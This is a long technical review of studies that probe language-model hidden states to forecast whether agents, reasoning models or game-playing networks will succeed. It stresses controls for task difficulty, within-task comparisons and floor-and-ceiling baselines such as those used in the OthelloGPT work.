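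Ruan and colleagues kept tasks separate between training and testing, but they pooled attempts at different tasks when computing AUROC. They collected eight attempts at each of 100 TextCraft tasks and four at each of 200 WebShop tasks. Of the pairs of successful and failed attempts that AUROC compares, at most 1 per cent in TextCraft and 0.5 per cent in WebShop can therefore come from the same task. Their baseline used the model's token probabilities, the amount of text and the number of error messages, but not the content of the task, so a probe could beat it by detecting task difficulty.

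One of their results is hard to attribute to the prompt alone. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the AUROC rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third. A probe that judged difficulty from the shopping request could have done so in the first round, so the third-round probe must have used information that appeared later. This might be a mistake by the agent, or search results showing that the shop has few suitable products, which would make the task hard for every attempt. Since the models are small, a real run-level signal would also fit the pattern in LiveClawBench. Comparing the eight attempts at each TextCraft task would test for such a signal directly.

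*Goal-Drift Probes* reports an even higher figure, an AUROC of 0.989 for predicting failure three steps ahead in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The result holds up against controls that use permuted labels, random projections and the removal of all linear information about the step number. But none of these controls holds the task constant, and a probe could identify the agent's task from the same hidden states with 83 per cent balanced accuracy.

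Hidden states can also help detect failure after a run has ended. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how far the hidden states of a customer-service agent lay from those of known successful runs. Using this distance to detect failures gave an AUROC of 0.787, which fell to 0.679 after they removed the effect of transcript length. They too compared runs across tasks.

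In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe FailFast-RestartSmart, a system for stopping and restarting coding agents. They trained a small language model to read the issue and the agent's recent steps, without access to hidden states. Part of the training used pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task, matched for progress. But they measured the model's performance across all test tasks together. They also suppressed alarms for the first 20 steps because early predictions were too noisy.

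The ablations suggest that much of the monitor's performance comes from the issue and the agent's progress, but that the recent steps add something. When allowed to stop 25 per cent of successful Qwen3.6-27B runs, the monitor caught 68 per cent of failures. Without the recent steps, it caught 56 per cent.

At the same setting, about 20 per cent of the failed runs that the monitor had stopped succeeded when restarted from scratch after the alarm, but 27.5 per cent of the successful runs it had stopped failed on the second attempt, and the overall success rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Most of the failures it caught were evidently on tasks where another attempt would fail as well. Letting the new attempt reuse the old one's edits raised the gain to 5.2 points.

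Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how accurate a monitor would have to be for stopping runs early to increase, on its own, the number of tasks solved. They replayed recorded Laguna runs under a fixed token budget, with simulated monitors of known accuracy that could stop a run after five turns. When tasks were already well chosen, adding a monitor increased the number solved only if its within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. Information about task difficulty was useful at far lower accuracy. With 2 million tokens, Qwen solved 162 tasks when they chose tasks using Laguna's results and updated the choice as they went, compared with 53 when they took the tasks in turn.

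The best evidence for a strong run-level signal comes from *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026), which compares attempts at the same task. The researchers collected 50 runs per task and model on three benchmarks, covering customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, and kept only tasks with mixed results. A text encoder turned each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers. Simple classifiers trained on about 33 labelled runs of a task then predicted the outcomes of its other runs. The best classifier for each combination of benchmark and model had an average AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95.

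These scores are for complete runs, which can contain the decisive mistake. For runs in progress, Gill and colleagues trained a predictor that uses a few labelled runs of the task as examples and makes no prediction when its confidence is low. At a strict confidence threshold, it stopped 45 per cent of the customer-service runs early, and 84 per cent of its predictions were correct. On function calling, it stopped 37 per cent of runs early, and 90 per cent of its predictions were correct. On medical diagnosis, it performed near chance. Accuracy depends on how often the agent fails each task, so these figures are weaker evidence than a within-task AUROC. They still suggest that useful information can appear before a run ends.

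The hidden-state test on Laguna and Qwen could detect only signs of failure that are similar across tasks, because its probes were trained on some tasks and tested on others. The early sign of a bad attempt may instead be specific to one task, such as opening the wrong one of two similar files. A classifier trained on labelled runs of that task could learn this sign, but ten attempts per task are too few to train a probe that takes 2,048 numbers as input.

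### What remains of the horizon result

If an agent had worked out a correct fix early in its run, and its hidden states represented that plan in a form that a linear probe could detect on new tasks, the probe should separate successful attempts from failed ones. After ten turns, it barely separates them. This weakens the planning interpretation of the horizon curves, especially at long range, where the scores were already low and task difficulty could account for much of them.

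The early-turn test doesn't refute that interpretation, because the two studies predict different things. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the first ten turns to predict how the run would end. Silva and colleagues used steps throughout the first half of long runs to predict whether the program would pass k steps later. At step 30, an agent might represent a correct edit that it will make at step 35, but a probe at turn 10 would have no access to that representation. The early-turn test therefore provides little evidence about small values of k, where the scores are highest.

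The runs also differ. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues left out Laguna runs of more than 16,000 tokens to limit memory use. The main horizon curves come from long runs, most of which probably exceed that limit.

An agent can also have a definite plan that is wrong. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta, 2026) describes agents that settle on one reading of the evidence early and spend the rest of the run defending it. Mehta compared hidden states across several runs and found that their convergence is an early sign of whether the runs will follow a consistent course, though that course may be wrong. Hidden states could therefore help predict what the agent will do next without helping much to predict whether the tests will pass. Training probes to predict which file or function the agent will edit next would test for a plan more directly. The recorded runs already contain those edits, along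 with the repeated attempts needed to compare predictions within a task.

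## Reasoning models: predicting a correct answer before it is written

A model that solves a mathematics problem in writing gets no test results or error messages along the way. Once it has read the question, the rest of its solution depends only on its own computation and, if it samples tokens at random, on chance. An early forecast is therefore more likely to succeed here than with a coding agent, whose next steps also depend on what its commands return. Several studies report such forecasts, some from the first few tokens of a solution and some from the question alone. Most compare answers to different questions, so the difficulty confound applies to them too.

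### Forecasts from the question and the first few tokens

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer trivia questions correctly, using its hidden states after it had read the question and before it had written anything. They tested models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions and predicted success better than the models' stated confidence.

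A probe at that point can only estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that, on mathematics and programming questions, this estimate differs systematically from human judgments of difficulty and changes with how the model selects its tokens. A benchmark's difficulty labels are therefore only a rough substitute for what a probe may be detecting.

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, compared hidden states with the text of the question. They used two models and three sets of mathematics problems, and balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. Their probe was a small neural network. For the comparison they trained a classifier on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which had access only to the text. These are the percentages of correct predictions before the first token of the solution:

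| Model | Problems | Hidden states | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AQuA (algebra) | 60.0 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Olympiad | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese school exams | 69.1 | 66.2 |
| Mistral 7B | AQuA (algebra) | 64.7 | 60.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Olympiad | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Chinese school exams | 67.1 | 65.5 |

The hidden states do better in all six cases, but by only 1.6 to 7.3 points. Each test set has 1,000 questions, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance. Afzal and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the hidden states contain information about intermediate calculations. It could also mean that Llama and Mistral represent the difficulty of a mathematics problem better than BERT does.

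They also repeated the test at later points in the solution. A probe that followed the model's progress should improve as the model writes more of the solution, but for Llama on Olympiad problems, accuracy was 76.4 per cent before the first token and 75.9 per cent after the last. For Mistral on AQuA, accuracy rose from 64.7 to 80.2 per cent, though most of the gain came in the last tenth of the text, where the model usually states its answer.

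*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports the highest early score. Earlier probes on the question alone had struggled with mathematics, so David probed the model after it had written a few tokens. David used 750 problems from levels 1 and 2 and 750 from levels 4 and 5 of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with five difficulty levels. After only four tokens, a linear probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an average AUROC of 0.84. A baseline that combined text length with the model's uncertainty about the next token reached 0.59 after eight tokens.

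Neither feature in that baseline describes the question, and leaving out the middle level makes this a serious omission. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models, solved 85.1 per cent of the easier problems and 32.1 per cent of the harder ones. Imagine a predictor that has access only to the group a problem belongs to. If we draw one solved and one failed problem at random:

- In 59.5 per cent of pairs the solved problem is from the easier group and the failed one from the harder group, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
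- In 4.9 per cent it is the other way round, and the ranking is wrong.
- In the remaining 35.6 per cent both problems are from the same group, which is a tie.

The AUROC is 0.595 + 0.356/2, or about 0.77, without any information from the solution. David's probe also scored 0.77 among the easier problems and 0.72 among the harder ones, so it detected more than which group a problem was in. But the problems within a group still differ in difficulty, and David had the models always choose the most probable token, so each model produced only one solution per problem and there are no repeated attempts to compare.

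The 512-token limit creates another difficulty, because 566 of the 1,500 solutions were unfinished when they reached it. Many of the failures may be solutions that were cut off, in which case the probe could be predicting length as well as correctness.

### Adding the question to the baseline

A question-only baseline is a predictor trained on facts available before the model starts writing. Bulut tested whether adding signals from early in the solution improves on such a baseline. The solutions came from two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty. The baseline used the problem's MATH level and topic, five simple counts from its text, and which model wrote the solution. The fuller predictor added fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as the average uncertainty about the next token and how much the hidden state changed from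 one token to the next. Bulut fixed the features, the method and the criterion for success in advance, and ran the test once on problems not used in training.

The baseline had an AUROC of 0.83 and the fuller predictor 0.85. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.054 to 0.167, so it includes zero. With a second target, whether the model could solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, adding the early signals lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.78, and the interval for this change also includes zero.

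This is weak evidence against an early signal. The main test had only 33 runs, and its interval includes a substantial gain. For Gemma, the baseline already ranked all the test runs perfectly, so nothing could have improved on it. For Ministral, the baseline scored 0.69, and the early signals raised that to 0.76. The fifteen summaries could also miss something that a probe on the full hidden state would find.

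Bulut's analysis of public data shows more clearly that difficulty alone can produce AUROCs in the range published for probes on the hidden states of reasoning models, which is 0.79 to 0.95. The dataset contains 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to 91,573 problems. Bulut scored each solution by the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. For 92 per cent of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score only records whether that attempt was correct. This crude measure uses neither the question nor the solution, but it had an AUROC of 0.873. The same method reached 0.917 on 64 graduate-level science questions, which Llama-3.3-70B had attempted 256 times each.

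### One probe, scored across problems and within them

To find out what an actual probe detects, Bulut reconstructed David's experiment on a public collection of 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, had generated the solutions. Bulut ran them through a compressed copy of the model to recover the hidden states, then trained a linear probe on the last four tokens at each of ten points, from the 4th token to the 512th.

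At the fourth token the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, very close to David's 0.84. Bulut also scored the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect solutions. The average within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a confidence interval from 0.466 to 0.527, and it was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points. That average gives more weight to problems with more failures. Weighting by the number of pairs instead gives 0.515 at the fourth token, with an upper limit of 0.562. The comparison includes 5,632 solutions, so it is much more sensitive than the test on 33 runs, and it makes a strong signal common to most problems unlikely.

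The pooled score also fell quickly, to 0.59 at the 16th token and about 0.55 from the 32nd. Bulut attributes this to information about the question, which the first few hidden states still carry but which fades as the model continues writing. David's scores stayed around 0.8 for roughly the first 100 tokens, so the reconstruction accounts for David's result at the fourth token better than for the later ones. One possible reason for the difference is that the reconstructed solutions could run to 32,000 tokens, while David's limit was 512. Detecting that a solution would be long would therefore have helped a probe less in the reconstruction.

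A probe trained across problems could miss a signal hidden by differences between the problems. After seeing these results, Bulut subtracted the problem's average from each hidden state, which removes everything the attempts have in common, and trained new probes on what was left. The within-problem AUROC was 0.490 at the fourth token, rose to 0.556 at the 32nd and then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. So the attempts differ slightly in a way that carries over from one problem to another.

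Using a separate probe for each problem, Bulut found a strong signal in three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at the fourth token. The model seldom failed these problems, which account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had given an answer with little or no reasoning. In the third, the lengths were similar, and the content seems to have diverged early. The probes showed no such signal on the problems the model failed most often.

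Bulut limits the conclusion to small models and mathematics. Results may differ for larger models and for hidden states taken just after a model has written an intermediate answer, where other researchers have reported AUROCs above 0.9.

### Continuing a solution or starting again

If an attempt contains a crucial early step, continuing from that step should succeed more often than starting again. Researchers looking for breakthroughs in reasoning test this without a probe. They cut a solution at several points, let the model continue from each point a few times, and look for a sudden rise in the success rate. But the rate can also rise because less work remains and the rest now fits within the token limit.

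Bulut's restart control separates these explanations by giving a fresh attempt the same total number of tokens. If t is the number of tokens already written and B the number allowed for continuing, then

advantage = (success rate when continuing from token t) − (success rate when starting afresh with t + B tokens)

B was 1,024 tokens of reasoning, plus a small reserve for the answer, so a solution cut at token 1,024 was compared with fresh attempts of 2,048 tokens. Bulut looked for partial solutions from which at least three-quarters of the continuations succeeded, with an advantage of at least 0.5, on problems the model could not reliably solve from scratch with 4,096 tokens. Exactly one of the 178 combinations of problem and model met these conditions.

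The conditions are strict, and partial solutions can still be useful. In all nine cases where Bulut could match the budgets exactly for a long partial solution, continuing had a higher success rate than restarting, with a median advantage of 0.31. These nine belong to a group of 13 cases, and in 11 of the 13, fresh attempts with up to 8,192 tokens also reached the three-quarters threshold. The partial solution mostly saved tokens and seldom led to an answer that fresh attempts could not reach. Each success rate is based on only four to eight attempts, so the individual comparisons are rough.

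The token budget mattered much more for Ministral than for Gemma. Excluding problems that a model solved almost at once, Ministral solved 0 per cent from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79 per cent with 8,192, while Gemma's share stayed at 10 to 12 per cent. For a model like Ministral, the label "incorrect" often means that the model ran out of tokens before finishing, so a probe trained on such labels will partly learn to predict how long a solution takes.

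The restart control shows that in these models a successful solution rarely depended on something found only in that attempt. It can't rule out planning, because a model could form an equally good plan in every fresh attempt.

### Two answers to the same question

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a clearer difference between attempts. A looped language model runs the same layers several times for each token. The study's main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times per token. It had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

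An earlier version of Kirin's test used all the text before the line marked as the final answer. In 56 per cent of the answers, the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe may have been detecting a stated answer rather than predicting one. Kirin corrected this by using only the first 48 tokens and excluding any answer that stated a conclusion within them. Kirin also found a problem with the token limit, like David's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 60.6 per cent of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448, 94.2 per cent of the answers that could be scored were correct.

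On the first set of logic questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for a baseline built from the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. Kirin then collected 1,164 new questions and added six facts about each question to the baseline, including the number of steps in the proof and the length of the prompt. Across these questions, the hidden states alone predicted about as well as the expanded baseline, with AUROCs of 0.683 and 0.681. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, but the confidence interval for that gain just includes zero.

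The probes did much better within questions. Kirin paired correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so difficulty could not explain a higher score for the correct one. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74 per cent of the 73 test pairs (confidence interval 64 to 83 per cent), compared with 52 per cent for the baseline.

The words written so far can explain the probe's accuracy. A simple classifier that weighs words by how often they occur, with no access to the hidden states, ranked 75 per cent of the same pairs correctly, and DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin trained for the purpose, ranked 72 per cent. On the first set of questions, the probe beat DeBERTa within questions by 0.096 in AUROC, but the difference was not clear on the pairs reserved for testing.

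The probe and the text classifier seem to detect how soon the model will answer. In 78 per cent of the 237 pairs from the second set, the incorrect answer came earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76 per cent of those pairs correctly, but only 52 per cent of the rest. Bulut's short failed solutions show the same pattern in another model. The signal provides real information about the attempt before the answer appears. But the model need not be representing its future, since it can start in a style that usually leads to a quick answer without having worked out what the answer will be.

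The result also holds for only one task and one version of the model. The probe ranked 53 per cent of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57 per cent of 102 pairs correctly on another version of Ouro. Both confidence intervals include chance level.

Kirin tried to use the signal to improve the model's answers by steering the hidden states, branching from altered states and running more loops on questions the probe marked as hard. None of these helped. The probe was more useful for deciding which finished answers to discard. When the model could decline 30 per cent of the questions, using the probe to choose them raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 percentage points.

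In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had a model ask a question about its own partial solution, and trained a probe on the hidden states before and after the question to predict how often the solution would end correctly. The probe and a separate model that grades reasoning steps then decided when to interrupt a solution, answer the model's question and have it rewrite the step. Of the interrupted solutions, 51.4 per cent were for problems that the model got wrong without help, so the selection worked reasonably well. But the interruptions raised accuracy on those solutions by 0.22 percentage points, because they made correct solutions wrong about as often as they fixed incorrect ones. Luo and colleagues had no question-only baseline, and the probe's scores correlated with the difficulty of the problem. If the probe mainly detected difficulty, it would have selected problems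 on which a second try is also likely to fail.

### Hidden states from the same position

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a written solution will recover the correct answer in a run that must answer immediately. Their position-matched control holds the task, the layer and the success rate at each position fixed. It gave a similar result for a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where the real probes had a mean AUROC of 0.80 and the control probes 0.53.

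The control does not hold the question fixed, so difficulty remains a possible explanation. Mehrafarin and Konstas report that the probes are no better on tasks that the models find easy, but this compares whole tasks, and each probe works within a single task, where some questions are still easier than others. Comparing recovering and failed states from the same question, at matched positions, could settle whether difficulty is the explanation, and about 96 per cent of their questions have both kinds of state.

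Their steering experiment does hold the question constant. For each question, they computed one average of the recovering states and another of the failed states from the same solution. They then rotated the hidden state of the immediate-answer run towards one of the two averages. Without rotation, Llama answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly in these runs. Rotation towards the recovering average raised this to 80 per cent, and rotation towards the failed average lowered it to 9 per cent.

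The contrast follows partly from the definition of a recovering state, which is one that produces the correct answer when inserted at that same place. The experiment shows that this effect persists after averaging over many tokens. It doesn't show that a forecaster could have identified the recovering states in advance, since the labels depend on the correct answer. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46 per cent. Whatever leads the model to the correct answer is therefore specific to the question, and may be the answer itself or an intermediate result. A probe that works on new questions must rely on something the questions share, so the probe and the steering may succeed for different reasons.

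### Probing for difficulty itself

The difficulty confound assumes that difficulty is available in the hidden states. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested this directly by making difficulty the probe's target. They used 1,040 questions about planning problems, divided into eight tasks such as listing the actions that are possible now or naming one that can never become possible. From the results of models in three families, they estimated two kinds of difficulty for each question:

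P(correct) = sigmoid(θ₁ − b₁) × sigmoid(θ₂ − b₂)

As in the model Krsteski and Meyer used for coding tasks, θ stands for ability and b for difficulty. The first pair of θ and b is for working out the effects of individual actions, and the second is for searching through reachable situations. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other.

Huang and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict b₁ and b₂ from the hidden states of two Qwen3.5 models. They tested each probe on a task that was absent from its training data. The numbers below are mean squared errors, so lower is better:

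| Predictor | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Hidden states with syntax regressed out | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Syntax features only | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Task identity only | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Hidden states, shuffled targets | 3.99 | 4.24 |

The syntax features are four simple properties of the formal problem: the number of actions, the number of predicates, the length of the plan and a rough measure of the number of choices. Huang and colleagues regressed these features out by using a linear model to predict the hidden states from them and subtracting the prediction. They then trained the probe on the remainder, called the residualised hidden states.

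Probes trained on the residualised states still beat every baseline, so they use more than these four properties. But the smaller model's advantage over the task-identity baseline shrinks only from 0.71 to 0.63, while the larger model's falls from 1.28 to 0.40. After the subtraction, the smaller model predicts better, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the signal strengthens with model size. The subtraction may also remove too much, because if a network computes something useful that correlates with the length of the plan, part of that is removed too.

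The task-identity baseline is weak because it gives each task its own label, and the test task's label never occurs in training. It can therefore do little more than predict an average, and its error of 4.00 is almost the same as the smaller model's error with shuffled targets. Hidden states can reveal that a new task resembles a familiar one, for instance that asking which facts can become true is like asking which actions can become possible. The probe could then apply the familiar task's difficulty to the new one. Huang and colleagues also chose the best layer by its error on the test tasks, which gives the hidden states an advantage over baselines that have no layers to choose from.

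Despite these reservations, a linear probe can estimate difficulty for a kind of question it was not trained on. An outcome probe could use the same information to rank answers to unfamiliar questions without detecting anything about the attempt. Residualising would be a poor safeguard against this, because it removes only what a linear model can predict from the listed features.

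## Othello and strategic games: how much the input gives away

Baselines are easier to specify for board games than for mathematics problems, where a question-only baseline is always incomplete because nobody can list every feature that makes a problem hard. The rules of a board game determine what follows from the moves, so a researcher can state exactly which information a simple predictor may use and can sometimes work out the best score any predictor could reach. Garg proposes comparing every probe score with both the simple predictor's score and the best possible score.

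### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The method starts by separating the full input from a restricted description of it, which leaves out the computation the network is supposed to have done. The floor is the best score a predictor can reach from the restricted description, and the ceiling is the best it can reach from the full input. No probe can beat the ceiling, since hidden states hold no information that the input lacks. The gap between the two is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

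normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple features, and 1 means it recovers everything the input supports. The three quantities are accuracies for categorical targets and R² values for numerical ones, where R² is the share of the target's variation that a predictor explains.

In Garg's results for scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, probes for a measure of biological variability had an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Most of this difference came from the data. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and both ceilings were 0.97, so the probes recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57 and 52 per cent.

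The closest earlier method is conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *Conditional probing* (2021). It trains one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the hidden states, and reports the gain. The original baseline was the network's first layer, which represents each word without its context, whereas Garg's floor uses features of the input chosen to suit the question. Conditional probing also has no ceiling. In one of Garg's experiments, small transformers had to combine the results of several studies, and Garg then changed the data to reveal less about a hidden quantity. The share of headroom recovered stayed at 0.95, but the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 because the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33. Without a ceiling for comparison, that fall in gain could look like a worse representation.

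Conditional probing can detect what a network's hidden states add to the baseline even when a probe on those states alone scores below the floor. This may happen when the network discards an easy fact while computing a harder one. Garg's normalised score can then understate what the network contributes, so it makes sense to report both measures.

### One board, two sets of labels

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A filled square never becomes empty again, but its disc can change colour many times.

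In 2022, Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million game transcripts that list only the squares played. The network learned to predict legal next moves almost perfectly without being given the rules or shown a board. Li and colleagues reported that probes could recover the board from its hidden states. Because the moves determine the board, the maximum score for such a probe is exactly 1.

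Garg built three floors, each adding features to the one before, and compared them with linear probes on 1,000 games of random legal moves. One set of labels marks each square as black, white or empty, and the other marks it as mine, theirs or empty from the point of view of the player about to move.

| Predictor | Black, white or empty | Mine, theirs or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 0.46 | 0.46 |
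| Floor: square and move number | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Floor: also the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Floor: also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.74 | 0.99 |

The third floor is the score for describing the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. With squares labelled black or white, the probe scores 0.74 and the floor is 0.80, so the normalised score is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. With squares labelled mine or theirs, the probe closes 92 per cent of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, calculated from unrounded scores.

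An accuracy of 0.74 is below the floor's 0.80. About 46 per cent of the squares are empty, and the floor gets all of these right because it records which squares have been played on. It is right on only 64 per cent of the occupied squares, so its overall accuracy is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64, or about 0.80. A probe could therefore score well above chance mainly by telling filled squares from empty ones.

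A linear probe can score poorly for black and white even if the network has the information. "Mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's turn, and a linear probe adds up features, so it cannot reverse the meaning of one feature according to the value of another. A nonlinear probe can, and it reached 0.89, or 45 per cent of the headroom. The floors in the table also come from predictors that may be nonlinear, which puts a linear probe at a disadvantage. With a linear floor the comparison is closer, at 0.76 against 0.74, but the conclusion is the same. Adding the hidden states to the floor's features changed accuracy by −0.001 for black and white and by +0.18 for mine and theirs.

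The network also uses this board to predict legal moves. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, edited the represented state of an occupied square in each of 1,000 positions, choosing only edits that should change which moves are legal. They added the probe's direction for the new state to the hidden states at every layer. The network's predictions then matched the legal moves on the edited board with almost no errors, even after several edits at once. They tried ten edit strengths for each position, which may make the result look somewhat better than it is.

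These experiments are strong evidence that OthelloGPT works out the present board, including the flips, and uses it to determine which moves are legal. This isn't lookahead, because the board is the result of past moves and a move's legality doesn't depend on what comes after it. Planning also wouldn't help the network predict games of random moves, since those moves aren't chosen for being good.

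### Inferring an opponent's strategy

In games with hidden information, the probe's target is closer to the future, because a player's hidden strategy determines what that player will do next. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had language models play several such games. In the simplest, two players each choose action A or B in every round, and the payoffs depend on both choices. The prompt gave the payoffs and the history of play. Linear probes on the model's hidden states just before it chose an action predicted the opponent's strategy (its fixed probability of playing A), which of two listed types the opponent belonged to, and the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.

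Sobotka and colleagues compared the probes for Llama 3.1 70B with a linear predictor that used only observable features of the game: the past actions and payoffs, the payoff table, the round number and, when predicting the opponent's type, the candidate strategies or payoff tables. This baseline predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did. It stayed at chance for the equilibrium and the opponent's type, which the probe predicted well.

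The difference arises because a fixed strategy can be estimated just by counting how often the opponent has played A. That frequency is also the natural forecast of the opponent's next action, so a probe that predicted that action in these games might only be reading a count.

Identifying the type is harder. In one prompt, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each A multiplies the odds in favour of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, and each B multiplies them by 0.37/0.72 = 0.51. These probabilities change from game to game, so the weight of each observation does too, and a linear predictor with fixed weights cannot adjust for that.

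The equilibrium is a ratio. Suppose that the first player receives a if both play A, b if only the second plays B, c if only the first plays B, and d if both play B, and that the second player loses whatever the first one gains. If neither player has a single best action to settle on, the first should play A with probability

p = (d − c) / (a − b − c + d)

No weighted sum of the four payoffs reproduces this formula.

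Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the model itself transforms the observations into an estimate of the hidden quantity. That seems right, but their baseline isn't a floor in Garg's sense. It receives everything that determines the answer, so an ideal predictor with the same features would reach the ceiling, leaving no headroom. The baseline falls short only because it has to be linear. The comparison therefore shows that the answer is more accessible in the hidden states than in the prompt, but not that it is hard to compute. A small nonlinear predictor might learn the equilibrium from four payoffs quite easily, and the boosted decision trees and small neural networks that Garg allows for a floor would be a tougher test.

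The models also don't make full use of these estimates. Steering the hidden states towards a particular belief about the opponent had only a weak effect on the models' actions. The opponent's type was hardest to decode in the version of the type task where the prompt gave two candidate payoff tables and no strategies, yet Llama chose the best response in 94 per cent of those games. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model may act directly on the history and the payoffs, without first working out the type.

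### Features that help now and later

A probe can beat a well-chosen baseline without detecting anything the network computed to prepare for later steps. Recognising that a text is French helps a language model predict the next word, and the same information helps predict the fiftieth. A probe for later words would pick up this information even if the model had computed it only to predict the next word.

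Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The alternative is pre-caching, in which the model computes something for use at a later position, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. Ordinary training can encourage pre-caching because later positions in a transformer read the hidden states of earlier ones through attention, so reducing the error at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions.

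Myopic training blocks this adjustment. Later positions can still use the earlier hidden states, but their errors no longer change how the network computes those states. Each position therefore learns only to predict its own next token. If a myopic model does as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough for the task. The myopia gap is the difference between the two models' losses (measures of prediction error).

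Wu and colleagues first tried a task designed to require pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer received a random number x and a switch. It had to return x if the switch was off, or the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers if it was on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, but it can compute each one when the number arrives and store it. With the switch always on, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.0074, while the myopic model had a loss of 1.26, the same as it would get by always answering zero. The ordinary model learned to store the sines even when the switch was on only one time in a hundred.

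The result was different for natural language. Myopic training did little harm to GPT-2, a small language model, and this favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Myopic training did more harm to Pythia 2.8B, so pre-caching seems to grow with scale. The task matters as well. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the computation before the first output token is informative mainly about the next few tokens in models trained on an artificial grammar, but also about much later tokens in models trained to find paths through a graph.

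Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, applied myopic training to a smaller, six-layer network on Othello. Training became much less stable, the myopic network never performed as well as the ordinary one, and probes recovered the board from it much less accurately. Learning from the errors of later predictions therefore seems to help the network build its board representation.

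Rofin and colleagues counted a square as useful for predicting the next move if flipping its disc would change which moves are legal. Probes on the ordinary network read useful squares better than useless ones, and the difference grew in deeper layers. But they could still read the useless squares, so something in training must have led the network to track them.

Rofin and colleagues repeated the training run and divided every weight update into three parts. The table gives the 95 per cent confidence intervals for how much each part contributed to the representation of a square:

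| Source of the update | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later predictions that read this hidden state | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Weights shared with other positions | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Pre-caching, the middle row, makes a small positive contribution for useless squares. Shared weights probably contribute more. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned at positions where a square matters also runs at positions where it doesn't. A network can therefore hold information that will be useful later without having been trained to prepare it at that position.

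The Othello results call for caution because they come from a single random seed, and Rofin and colleagues calculated the contributions for only 16 central squares. Besides removing the incentive to prepare for the future, myopic training also removes the incentive to learn computations in which one attention step prepares the input for another. On an artificial task that needs two such steps, myopic models reached 76 per cent accuracy, while ordinary ones reached 99 or 100. The myopic network's weaker board representation may partly reflect this general limitation.

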